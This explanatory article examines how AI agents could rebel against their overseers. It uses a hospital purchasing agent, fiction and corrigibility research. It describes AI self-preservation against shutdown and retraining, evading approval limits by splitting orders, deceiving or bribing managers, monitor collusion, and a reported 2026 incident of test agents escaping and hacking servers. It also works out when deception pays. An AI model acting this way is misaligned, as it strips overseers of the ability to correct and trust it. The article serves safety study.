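# AI rebellion against oversight: how an AI could blackmail, bribe, deceive or hack its overseers, and whether that takes a single superintelligence

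## What AI rebellion, oversight and a single dominant intelligence mean

AI rebellion is sustained action by one or more AI systems to escape or weaken the authority of the people and institutions that oversee them. It is narrower than AI takeover, which usually means a future in which AI systems replace human decisions altogether. A takeover could happen without rebellion, for example if people handed over one decision after another because machines made them faster and more cheaply. A rebellion could also stop far short of a takeover. An AI system that made it impossible for one company to switch it off would be rebelling, even if it then carried on with its work.

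The definition of rebellion covers what an AI system does to the checks on its own conduct. It doesn't require anger or a mass attack by robots, and it leaves open whether anything like a feeling motivates the system.

### A hospital's purchasing agent

Suppose a group of hospitals buys its supplies through an *AI agent*, an AI system that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as email, code or payments. The agent tracks the stock of gloves, syringes and infusion pumps, writes to suppliers, compares their offers and pays their bills. It can place orders under $20,000 by itself, but larger orders need a manager's approval. Suppliers write to the purchasing department's shared mailbox, so the agent reads everything that arrives there, including messages unrelated to supplies.

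An *overseer* is a person or body with the power to inspect, correct, restrict or switch off an AI system. The purchasing agent has three overseers: the department's manager, the hospital group's internal auditor, and an outside regulator. None of them could read the thousands of messages the agent sends each month, so the hospital group also runs a *monitor*, a program (often itself an AI) that watches an agent and raises alarms. The agent's *oversight chain* is everyone and everything that can check it, from the monitor up to the regulator.

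| Part of the chain | What it sees | What it can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor | Every message, order and payment, as it happens | Raise an alarm with the manager |
| Purchasing manager | Alarms, requests for approval, the agent's weekly summary | Refuse an order, tighten the agent's limits, switch it off |
| Internal auditor | A sample of past orders, a few times a year | Question the manager, report to the board |
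| Outside regulator | Annual filings, complaints, an occasional inspection | Fine the hospital group, or order it to withdraw the agent |

The monitor in this chain has nearly all the information but can only raise an alarm. The regulator could end the whole arrangement but knows about it mostly from paperwork. Only the manager can stop the agent within minutes, and much of what the manager knows comes from the monitor or from the agent's own summaries.

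An AI system is *misaligned* when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. Misalignment is much more common than rebellion and often mundane. Suppose the purchasing agent came to favour suppliers who reply quickly, because quick replies improved its scores in training, and the quality of the gloves fell. The agent would be misaligned, but the manager could still correct it after noticing the bad gloves. Rebellion starts when the agent's conduct makes such correction harder and keeps making it harder.

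### Two pictures of rebellion

In the most familiar picture of AI rebellion, a single superintelligence overpowers humanity. A *superintelligence* is a system that far outperforms people in nearly every field, and the standard story of how one might appear comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965, Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every such task could design a better machine, which could then design a better one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo points out that writers who quote the passage tend to leave out that condition. They also tend to leave out the first sentence of Good's paper, which says that human survival depends on building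 the machine soon.

An AI rebellion could end in a *dominant intelligence*, a single AI able to impose its will on everyone else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word *singleton* for any single decision-maker at the top level. The idea predates his term, and Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early thinking on the subject, traces it to a writer named Cade. Cade argued in 1966 that a nation directed by a superior machine would soon dominate the others, until the whole Earth had "a single supreme central authority". People who worked on the danger long focused on this scenario. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, describe the aim of their organisation, the Singularity Institute, as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

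In the other picture, one or more ordinary agents weaken the particular people and bodies that restrain them. This requires no intelligence explosion, and perhaps no exceptional intelligence, because the agents don't have to overpower or outthink humanity as a whole. One manager, one auditor, one regulator and a piece of software restrain the hospital's purchasing agent. The agent could get around them if alarms stopped reaching the manager, or if the manager had a private reason to ignore them. To bring this about, it could use blackmail, bribery, deception or hacking, all of which people have long used on supervisors. People outside the hospital group might not notice for months.

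More than one AI could take part. The monitor is also an AI, and if it kept quiet about the purchasing agent's conduct in return for something, that would be *collusion*, secret cooperation between parties meant to check or compete with each other.

These scenarios differ in how many AI systems are involved and in whom the systems have to overcome. The two differences are separate, since a lone superintelligence might begin with its own overseers, and many unremarkable machines might attack everybody at once. The methods also overlap. The philosopher Toby Ord, writing about takeover by a very capable AI, imagines it spreading copies of itself across the internet and using cyberattacks or blackmail to gain money and human helpers. Blackmail alone therefore doesn't distinguish the scenarios. The distinction lies in how much the AI must gain before it is free of control, and whether it needs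 dominance to gain it, though the need for dominance is disputed.

It can be unclear whether a group of AIs counts as one system or several. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, expected intelligent machines to communicate so closely that it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". He thought that if the first two appeared in America and Russia, they would presumably decide to join up. He welcomed this because separate machines might come into conflict, and he preferred a single "oracle" under the control of the United Nations. Today's agents raise the same question. A thousand copies of one model, each with its own task and mailbox, might count as one system or as a thousand, and the answer probably depends on how far they act together.

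### Early versions in fiction and science

In Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the play that gave English the word "robot", robots revolt openly without a single machine leading them. In the play, first staged in 1921, these artificial workers outnumber people by at least a thousand to one. They found an organisation at Le Havre, seize the firearms, telegraphs, radio stations, railways and ships, and issue a handbill ordering robots everywhere to kill all mankind and then return to work. Minutes before learning that the revolt has succeeded, Domin, the head of the factory, briefly believes it has failed. He plans to stop robots from colluding against people in future by building "National Robots" in every country, with different colours and languages, who will hate each other.

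In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four great computers, the Machines, run the economy of the world's four regions in 2052, and they have begun to make small errors. The errors damage people and companies linked to the Society for Humanity, a movement against the Machines. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin concludes that the Machines are making the errors on purpose. They have reasoned that humanity needs them, so they do a little harm to the individuals who threaten them, and they keep quiet about it to avoid resistance. A few opponents lose some of their influence, but there is no fighting and nobody dies.

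In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), an AI works through hired people. Wintermute, which belongs to a rich family, has a built-in need to merge with its other half, but the law restricts what AIs may become, and the Turing Registry enforces this. Wintermute cannot remove the barrier alone, so it builds a new personality over the mind of a broken former officer and uses him to recruit a team. The team includes Case, a hacker whose nervous system a former employer has damaged. Case gets a cure as a bribe and a slow poison as a threat, with the antidote promised if he finishes the job.

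Scientists were saying related things by the early 1950s. Turing (1951), in *Can digital computers think?*, a talk for BBC radio, supposed that people might manage to keep thinking machines subservient. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes the method Turing had in mind, "turning off the power at strategic moments", along with the remark that the species should feel greatly humbled all the same. Here the off switch works, and the injury is to human pride. Turing was less reassuring in another radio talk of about the same year, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. It would not take long, in that account, for machines to outstrip human powers, and at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. (Butler's own answer, in an essay of 1863, was that people should strike first and destroy every machine.)

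Good also wrote the early passage closest to the second picture. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), quoted by Muehlhauser, Good explained why being ready to cut the power might fail. The machine "could recommend the appointment of its own operators", recommend good pay for them, and pick older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots, leaving no person at the switch. It could also have its critics ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Until the robots arrive, each step is a seemingly reasonable recommendation that some human accepts. Good concluded that people should watch the "motivation" of machines, as they should with politicians.

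Good was writing about an ultraintelligent machine, though, so the passage does not establish that an ordinary agent could do the same. Good's machine also goes beyond its operators and ends up with the powers of a state. Asimov's Machines end up steering humanity, and Wintermute, after the merger, extends through the whole of cyberspace. In these works, capturing a few people is an early step toward much wider power. HAL 9000, the spaceship computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), comes nearer to a local rebellion, since it targets only the crew. HAL becomes convinced that the crew's readiness to disconnect it endangers the mission, and kills most of them before the survivor shuts it down.

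None of this fiction is evidence about real AI systems. Novelists need a plot, and Bostrom has warned of a "good story bias" towards futures that would make one. The plot of *Neuromancer* works because Gibson decided that it would. Fiction can supply distinctions, such as the one between a machine that fights its opponents and a machine that makes them matter less, and it is worth taking seriously for that limited purpose. The flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964* reproduces a line in which Good says that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously.

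The scientists' remarks deserve only somewhat more weight, since Turing and Good had no such machine to examine. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, describes most thought on the subject before the millennium as extremely speculative. In 1962, Good guessed that the ultraintelligent machine would arrive in 1978. The argument about operators may still be sound, but its support has to come from its own logic and from later tests.

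### What does not count as rebellion

Plenty of harm involving AI agents falls outside the definition of rebellion. Suppose a hospital employee tells the purchasing agent to send orders to a cousin's company and to keep them out of the auditor's sample. Oversight suffers, but this is misuse because the agent is following instructions in the employee's scheme. A rebellious agent may well have human helpers too. If the agent were pursuing a scheme of its own, and the manager accepted a favour from it in return for overlooking something, the manager would be an accomplice in a rebellion.

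Accidents are easier to distinguish from rebellion. Suppose the agent mistakes the price of a box of gloves for the price of one glove and orders a hundred times too many. The mistake may cost more than many rebellions would, but the agent does nothing to protect itself, and it complies when the manager cancels the order.

Rebellion is hard to identify when an agent oversteps a limit to finish its assigned task. Suppose infusion pumps run short on a Friday evening, replacements cost $30,000, and the manager has gone home. The agent splits the purchase into two orders of $15,000, each below its limit. It is misaligned, because it has evaded a check by a means nobody intended. But it has not rebelled, because it evaded the check only to get those pumps, and on Monday the manager has the same powers as on Friday. It would be rebelling if it went on to keep large orders from coming up for approval,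 or to stop the monitor from flagging split orders, because it would then be targeting the manager's authority over all orders.

The agent might be doing all this to keep the hospital supplied. An AI can rebel without having a secret goal of its own. HAL acts to protect its mission, and Asimov's Machines believe they are serving humanity. Rebellion differs from overstepping in that the agent acts against the overseers' authority itself and continues to do so.

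That leaves many borderline cases, including real ones. In the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI exchanged messages by a route nobody had foreseen, got onto the internet, and spent days hacking another company's servers. Their persistence and coordination are signs of rebellion. But if they broke out only to complete the test, and would have stopped as soon as they were told to, the episode was a severe case of overstepping. The outward events fit both readings, so an investigator would need to know what the agents were pursuing and what they did when somebody tried to stop them.

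## Why a machine without human motives could act against its overseers

An AI system could resist its overseers without fear, pride or resentment, because it usually can't finish its task if someone switches it off. Suppose a hospital's AI purchasing agent scores plans by how well they keep the shelves stocked, and picks the best. If a manager switches the agent off, the shelves will probably be emptier. Plans that keep the agent running therefore score better, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of the point: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

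In most of the arguments below, saying that such an agent "wants" to stay on means only that its options score higher if it keeps running. The score is its *utility*, a number for how well an outcome meets its aims, and the agent picks the action with the highest average utility. Real agents may not follow this rule exactly, which matters when predicting what they will do.

### Instrumental goals

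An *instrumental goal* is something an agent pursues because it helps with another aim. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, improve themselves and acquire resources. By "drives" he meant tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", not felt urges. The legal scholar Peter Salib disputes the claim about self-improvement.

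Nick Bostrom set out the general claim in 2012 under the name *instrumental convergence*. Some intermediate goals would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Staying switched on is the obvious candidate, because it would help an agent whether its aim was to buy gloves, prove theorems or make people happy.

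Retraining threatens an agent's aims in a different way, since the agent keeps running but works toward something else. Suppose the hospital group decides that its purchasing agent should care more about price and less about full shelves. If the agent judges the proposal by its present aim, it foresees emptier shelves and scores the proposal low. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) points out that this holds even if the agent understands that its programmers always meant it to have the other aim. The agent would then have a reason to make its programmers think that its aims already matched theirs.

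Philosophers dispute whether rationality requires an agent to protect its goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that it does not, because an agent that changes its goal no longer has the old one and so isn't neglecting the means to it. That may be right about rationality, but overseers still have reason to worry. An agent built to rank plans by its current goal will rank a plan that replaces that goal lower, whether or not rationality requires it to.

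### The off-switch game

An agent might still leave its off switch alone if it thought the person holding the switch knew something useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled this as a game with one human and one robot. The robot aims to do what is good for the human, but it isn't sure whether the action it is considering is good. It can act at once, bypassing the human, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. It can also switch itself off, which has a payoff of zero.

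Suppose the purchasing agent could sign a year's contract with a new glove supplier. It estimates a 0.6 probability that the contract is worth +10 to the hospital and a 0.4 probability that it is worth -10. If it signs at once, the average result is 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it defers to a manager who is always right, the manager approves the contract if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so the average result is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. In this case the agent has a reason to keep its off switch working, because the manager can use it to stop the agent's mistakes.

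Suppose the manager makes the wrong choice with probability *e* on either kind of contract, approving a good one with probability 1 - *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 - *e*) - 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 - 10*e*. This exceeds 2, the value of simply signing, only when *e* is below 0.4. If the manager tossed a coin, deferring would be worth 1, and the agent would do better to sign without asking.

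The agent's confidence changes the sums a good deal:

| Agent's confidence that the contract is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Deferring pays if the human's error rate is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | No error rate is low enough |

With these payoffs, the agent defers as long as it considers the manager less likely to err than itself. An agent certain that the contract is worth +10 gains nothing from a manager who may stop it. A perfect manager would approve the contract anyway, and one with error rate *e* would reduce its expected value to 10 × (1 - *e*). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that an agent certain of its action's value has a reason to disable the switch unless the human is perfectly rational, which no manager is.

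An agent's certainty can be justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler a big red off switch. But the agent decides based on what it believes, and a badly mistaken agent may be just as certain as a good one. It would then deny a competent auditor the off switch for much the same reason that the car denies it to the toddler.

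A fixed error rate is crude, since people tend to err more when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a human of that kind, facing an agent whose beliefs about the action's worth follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the agent's next best choice is then

Δ = σ² × E[π′] - |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, E[π′] is the average rate at which that probability rises as the action gets better, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the agent's best guess. Deferring is therefore more valuable when the agent is uncertain, provided the human responds to the action's real worth, and less valuable when the human overrules a guess the agent was fairly sure of. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found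 that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

Making agents very unsure of themselves can make them less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found this loss when an agent was less certain than its evidence warranted, and in their simulations it grew with the number of actions the agent had to choose among. They also note that in their game the human's decision is the agent's only source of information. An agent with another source might disable its off switch, find out for itself, and then decide.

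The more serious limitation is that the agent in the game is trying to do what is good for the human. Suppose training has left the purchasing agent with a preference for suppliers who reply quickly. The agent can learn from the manager's veto whether a contract is good for the hospital, but not whether the supplier replies quickly, so to this agent the veto is only an interruption. Deferring then has an expected value between the action's value and zero, which can't be better than the best choice the agent could make alone. The game is thus a promising way to design an agent that accepts correction, but it gives no reason to expect that an agent that already has the wrong aim will accept it.

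### The shutdown button

A developer might try to solve this by making obedience valuable to the agent. Soares and colleagues studied the simplest case, a button that tells the agent to shut down. They call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists outside correction, and they list five requirements for its utility function in this case. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button. It should have no incentive to prevent the press and none to cause it. It should build other agents only if they obey the button too. Otherwise it should do its normal work.

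It is difficult to decide how much a shutdown should be worth to the agent. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 to the purchasing agent, and there is an even chance that the manager will press the button. The agent could hide complaints about the gloves, which would cut the chance of a press to 10%. Or it could create an alarming mess in the orders, which would raise the chance to 90%. Either scheme would disrupt its work a little, so continued operation would be worth only 9.

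| Worth of a shutdown to the agent | Working honestly | Hiding complaints | Creating a mess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 7 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 16 | 13 | 9.7 | 15.3 |

The agent does best by preventing the press when a shutdown is worth only 4, and by provoking it when a shutdown is worth 16. Soares and colleagues prove both results in general. Even if a manipulation has some drawback for the agent, the agent gains overall from making the press less likely if the value of shutdown is low enough, and from making it more likely if the value is high enough. Soares and colleagues consider the incentive to cause a press potentially very dangerous. An agent that can't reach its own button might do deliberate harm until somebody pressed it.

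Honest work is the best choice in the middle row because both outcomes are worth the same. But if the purchasing agent found an exceptionally good supplier, normal operation would become worth more than 10, and the agent would again have a reason to avoid the button. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong's technique of *utility indifference* adjusts the value of shutdown to match whatever the agent expects from carrying on. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent will not give up even a small amount of utility to change the probability that the button is pressed.

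That version has two other flaws. Because the agent gets full compensation for a shutdown, it won't use any resources to keep the button working. If it writes software to run other machines, it also won't spend an extra minute making that software obey the button.

In the other failure, the agent causes the button to be pressed because this raises its score. Suppose a coin toss will give the agent 10 for heads and nothing for tails, so watching the coin has an expected value of 5. The agent could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value of carrying on, given no press, is 10. The compensation for a press is set to that value, so the agent gets 10 either way. Building the arm therefore scores twice as high as watching, even though the coin is no more likely to land heads.

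Soares and colleagues argue that penalizing an agent for deceiving its programmers doesn't remove the incentive, because an agent that still benefits from misleading them will look for methods the penalty doesn't cover. They preferred to look for a design that gives the agent no reason to search for such methods, but in 2015 they had not found one that met all five conditions. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) instead proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down. A dangerous system with access to its own off button would press it, so escaping human control would trigger its shutdown. Without that access, it would have the incentive in the table's bottom row.

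### When the overseer supplies the reward

When an agent is trained by *reinforcement learning*, its overseer can be the source of what it pursues as well as an obstacle to its aim. In this kind of training, a developer gives the agent numerical rewards for good results, and the agent learns which actions bring more of them. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that these rewards leave an ambiguity that no amount of ordinary experience can resolve.

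The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains, for general readers, an example in which a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. All the agent's past rewards have matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw, so a capable agent should consider it plausible that either one determines its reward. If a test takes little effort, the agent should run one, for example by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which gives the agent evidence that its reward depends on what the camera sees, and it plans accordingly.

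In the hospital example, the box is the manager's honest opinion and the camera is the system that records the manager's weekly rating. Satisfied managers and high recorded ratings have always gone together, so the agent could not learn from years of good purchasing which of the two it is working for. If it settled on recorded ratings, it would treat the manager as part of the process that produces them. The manager could then threaten its goal by giving an honest low rating or by correcting a false high one.

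Cohen and colleagues argue that an agent that has secured a reward of 1 can always make that reward slightly more certain to continue by using more energy to guard the camera against asteroids, cosmic rays or "meddling humans". A sufficiently advanced agent would eventually leave people no energy to live on. Reaching that stage requires an agent that can beat humanity in a contest for resources, but a much less capable agent could interfere with one manager's ratings.

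Both versions assume that the agent pursues reward. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes what a developer rewards during training from what the trained system tries to achieve, if anything. A child rewarded with sweets for tidying may end up liking tidy rooms, or liking sweets, or neither. Training probably leaves similar possibilities open for the purchasing agent, and nobody could tell from its good record alone which one occurred.

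Developers may also be able to build agents for which the argument fails. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2019) used diagrams of cause and effect to find designs that remove the incentive to tamper with reward. Cohen and colleagues discuss several remedies, including agents that plan only a short way ahead or imitate people, and explain their worries about each. Hutter co-wrote both papers, so the argument is best read as a warning about a class of designs.

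### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The arguments about staying switched on and securing rewards work case by case. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove a general result about agents. They describe a small world as a finite set of situations, or *states*, with fixed moves between them. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal agent chooses the moves that collect the most reward over time. The agent's *power* in a state is roughly how much reward it can expect to collect from there on, averaged over the reward functions it might have.

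Suppose an agent must choose one of three states to stay in permanently. One is shutdown, and the other two lie behind a door. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, and a state behind the door gets it in the other four. With ten states behind the door, shutdown would get the highest reward in only one in eleven of the possible assignments. Most assignments therefore favour going through the door to reach one of the states behind it, whatever those states are.

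Turner's theorems extend this to worlds in which rewards accumulate along a path. Under certain conditions, if one move leads to at least as many options as another, then at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the first move as favour the second. Shutdown usually leaves an agent with no further options, so fewer rearrangements tend to favour it. Turner and colleagues also conjectured that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

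*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* includes cases in which the move that brings more power is less likely to be optimal because it is a detour, so the results don't show that seeking power is always best. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results beyond perfect agents to any procedure that chooses by the expected utility of outcomes, and to many others. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), makes its prediction about real systems only "insofar as" a trained system optimises the reward function it was trained on, a condition that may well not hold.

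### Thorstad's and Gallow's objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that we can learn little about any actual agent by counting possible reward functions. An agent acts on the values it has, so what it would do if those values were shuffled is irrelevant. Using the count to predict behavior would require showing that training is about as likely to produce one arrangement of values as another. This needs a separate argument, because developers don't choose rewards by shuffling them.

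Thorstad also describes a world where a large network of harmless states called Dreamland replaces the single shutdown state. In Dreamland, the agent can only do things like count sheep. Dreamland has more states than the rooms outside, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there and staying. If that prediction is sound, developers have an easy fix, which is to build a Dreamland. If it is wrong because any sensible agent would see that one way of counting sheep is much like another, then counting states was never a reliable guide to whether agents avoid shutdown. This seems a serious problem for anyone who reads the theorems as forecasts. It is less of a problem for the argument about the purchasing agent, which rests on one known aim and involves no counting.

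Thorstad's broader complaint about instrumental convergence is that power can be useful for many goals without agents pursuing it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but that doesn't mean Thorstad would rob a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people and the rule of law. An even stronger claim is that agents would pursue power so far as to permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad calls this Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and finds that the leading arguments don't support it.

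But an agent can undermine its overseers without Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, if it has enough interest in avoiding correction to keep some alarms from reaching a manager. Thorstad's 2024 paper even accepts that some theorems establish the pursuit of keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, though not the pursuit of power. The comparison with the bank robber also applies to this smaller case, since the purchasing agent might have scruples too, or something that works like them.

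Thorstad offers some evidence that AI systems reject plainly immoral ways of reaching a goal. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already well behind the best when Thorstad wrote, was told to imagine itself as a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. Asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused for the obvious moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise a monstrous plan when somebody described it, but it is weak evidence of how an agent would act days into a difficult task, when choosing among small violations that nobody has pointed out.

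In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of their tests. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote an investigation of the episode, said in an interview that the agents had worked hard to get themselves better internet access, often reasoning that a general capability might help the group. Whatever scruples they had didn't prevent this behavior, which looks a lot like instrumental convergence in systems far less capable than the ones Bostrom had in mind.

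*Instrumental divergence* (Gallow 2024) tests the thesis with standard decision theory. It imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are unknown. According to Thorstad's summary, the analysis supports only tendencies to keep options open, preserve present desires and leave less to chance. These don't add up to a desire for power, because they can conflict. Gaining power early opens up more plans for later, which favours seeking it, but those plans also leave more to chance, which counts against it. Gallow has "no idea which of these biases will win out" in a given decision. Removing people might also close off options, since there would be fewer agents to deal with.

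*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) takes a middle position. It holds that the claim that power is a convergent goal has "at least an element of truth" but may not predict much, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give. Gallow's result also depends on knowing nothing about Sia, but overseers usually know a lot about an agent's situation. If developers regularly replace an agent with better models and its work is often interrupted, self-preservation would serve its aims more often than it would for an agent left alone.

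### An incentive among other incentives

Even a real incentive to resist may not lead to resistance. Carlsmith, a philosopher whose earlier work Thorstad criticizes, now says that work left the appeal to instrumental convergence too vague. He sets out three groups of conditions for an AI to seek power in a way its developers didn't intend. First, the AI must make plans, follow them through, and consider plans that involve breaking free. Second, it must care about consequences far enough ahead for power to be useful. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to hack into more computers, even if they would help. Third, breaking free must look better to the AI than any other option, given all its motives.

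Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal about $10 million, with an even chance of getting away with it. If she succeeds, she will have to live abroad under another name. Whether she tries depends on how much she wants the money on those terms, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, how badly she wants to avoid getting caught, and how happy she is with her job. Most employees don't try to steal from their companies, even though they could use $10 million.

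An example with invented numbers shows how the same factors might work for the purchasing agent. Suppose the manager plans to retrain the agent, which could keep its present aims by hiding problems from the manager. It values keeping those aims at 10, but its aversion to deceit subtracts 2, so successful deceit is worth 8. If the manager finds out, the hospital will withdraw the agent, which is worth 0. Hiding the problems is therefore worth 8*p*, where *p* is the probability of success. If the retraining is mild and would leave the agent with a future it values at 6, deceit is the better option only when *p* is above 0.75. If the retraining is drastic and would leave it with a future it values at 2, deceit is better whenever *p* is above 0.25. If its aversion to deceit were 9 instead of 2, deceit would be worse than retraining in both cases, even if it were certain to succeed.

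Overseers can therefore make rebellion less likely to succeed, make correction less damaging to the agent's aims, and train in stronger inhibitions. Carlsmith compares this to how societies discourage crime by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. Together, these measures can work without the agent being trustworthy with unlimited power, but they have to outweigh its reasons to rebel every time it faces that choice.

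The classic argument for rebellion mostly leaves out the agent's other motives and its alternatives because it assumes a superintelligence that could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Such a system needn't worry about failure and could probably find a route that its inhibitions didn't rule out, so even a slight preference for being in charge would be enough to motivate a takeover. If takeover is hard, those other motives and alternatives matter again, and Carlsmith thinks the case for expecting rebellion becomes much less clear.

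Carlsmith also describes *local* vulnerability, which is smaller in scale. An AI might have no chance of escaping or taking over anything, but its developers might still be relying on its good motives, or on restrictions that could fail, to stop it from manipulating its own training. For the purchasing agent, *p* in the calculation above is the chance of deceiving one manager and one monitor, which could be high even if the agent had no chance of overpowering humanity.

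## Why overseers may be an easier target than society as a whole

The hospital purchasing agent can escape correction if its manager, auditor and regulator all hold back. Thousands of other people work in the hospitals, but their opinion of the agent hardly matters unless they complain to one of these overseers.

If the agent instead tried to protect itself by force, locking the hospital group out of its own computers, it would have to deal with the technicians, the bank, the suppliers and soon the police, all of whom would know within hours that something was wrong. It would also wreck the arrangement it depends on, in which suppliers ship gloves because they trust the hospital's orders and the bank pays because the manager has authority to spend. But if the manager stays in the job and ignores the alarms, orders and payments continue, and the agent can use the manager's authority almost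 as if it were its own.

Influencing overseers may therefore take less effort because there are few of them, and it may gain more because they keep their authority. Whether it is easier depends on how hard it would be to defeat everyone instead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI could easily neutralize everyone else's defences. An AI with that advantage would have little reason to influence a purchasing manager. The argument for targeting overseers applies to AI systems without that advantage, for which defeating everyone would be prohibitively difficult or impossible. These systems would also gain less than they would by defeating everyone, since a compliant manager can give an agent job security and a budget for gloves but not control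 of a country.

### Who oversees a frontier model in late 2026

The purchasing agent probably runs on a model that an AI company built. That company can retrain the model or withdraw it from every customer at once, so its safety staff also oversee the agent. Outside evaluators and government offices oversee the company.

US state laws now give some of these people defined roles. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a report with each new model and a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. Roughly every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services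 a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. Employees who handle serious safety risks can take their concerns to the state attorney general or a federal authority, and the company may not retaliate. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 53 the first law of its kind in the country.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats much of the Californian text but assigns oversight to a single new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. To operate a frontier model in New York, a large developer must file a disclosure statement listing its names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

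Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor reports on whether the developer complies with the law's section on safety frameworks (DLA Piper, 2026). This is largely a check on whether a company keeps its own promises, so a company with weak promises could still get a good report. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). Developers must report serious incidents to both the attorney general and the state's emergency agency (Carahsoft, *IL AI Safety Measures Act*).

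| Law | In effect from | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Annual independent audit | Largest fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | 15 days | No | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | Yes, from January 1, 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

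In all three states the deadline shrinks to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

In California and New York, a developer must report a model that deceives the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. If the purchasing agent talked a hospital manager into ignoring alarms, its developer probably wouldn't have to report it, because the agent deceived a customer rather than the developer and the stakes were far too low. Both laws list extortion, theft, cyberattacks and evading control among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, but neither lists bribery.

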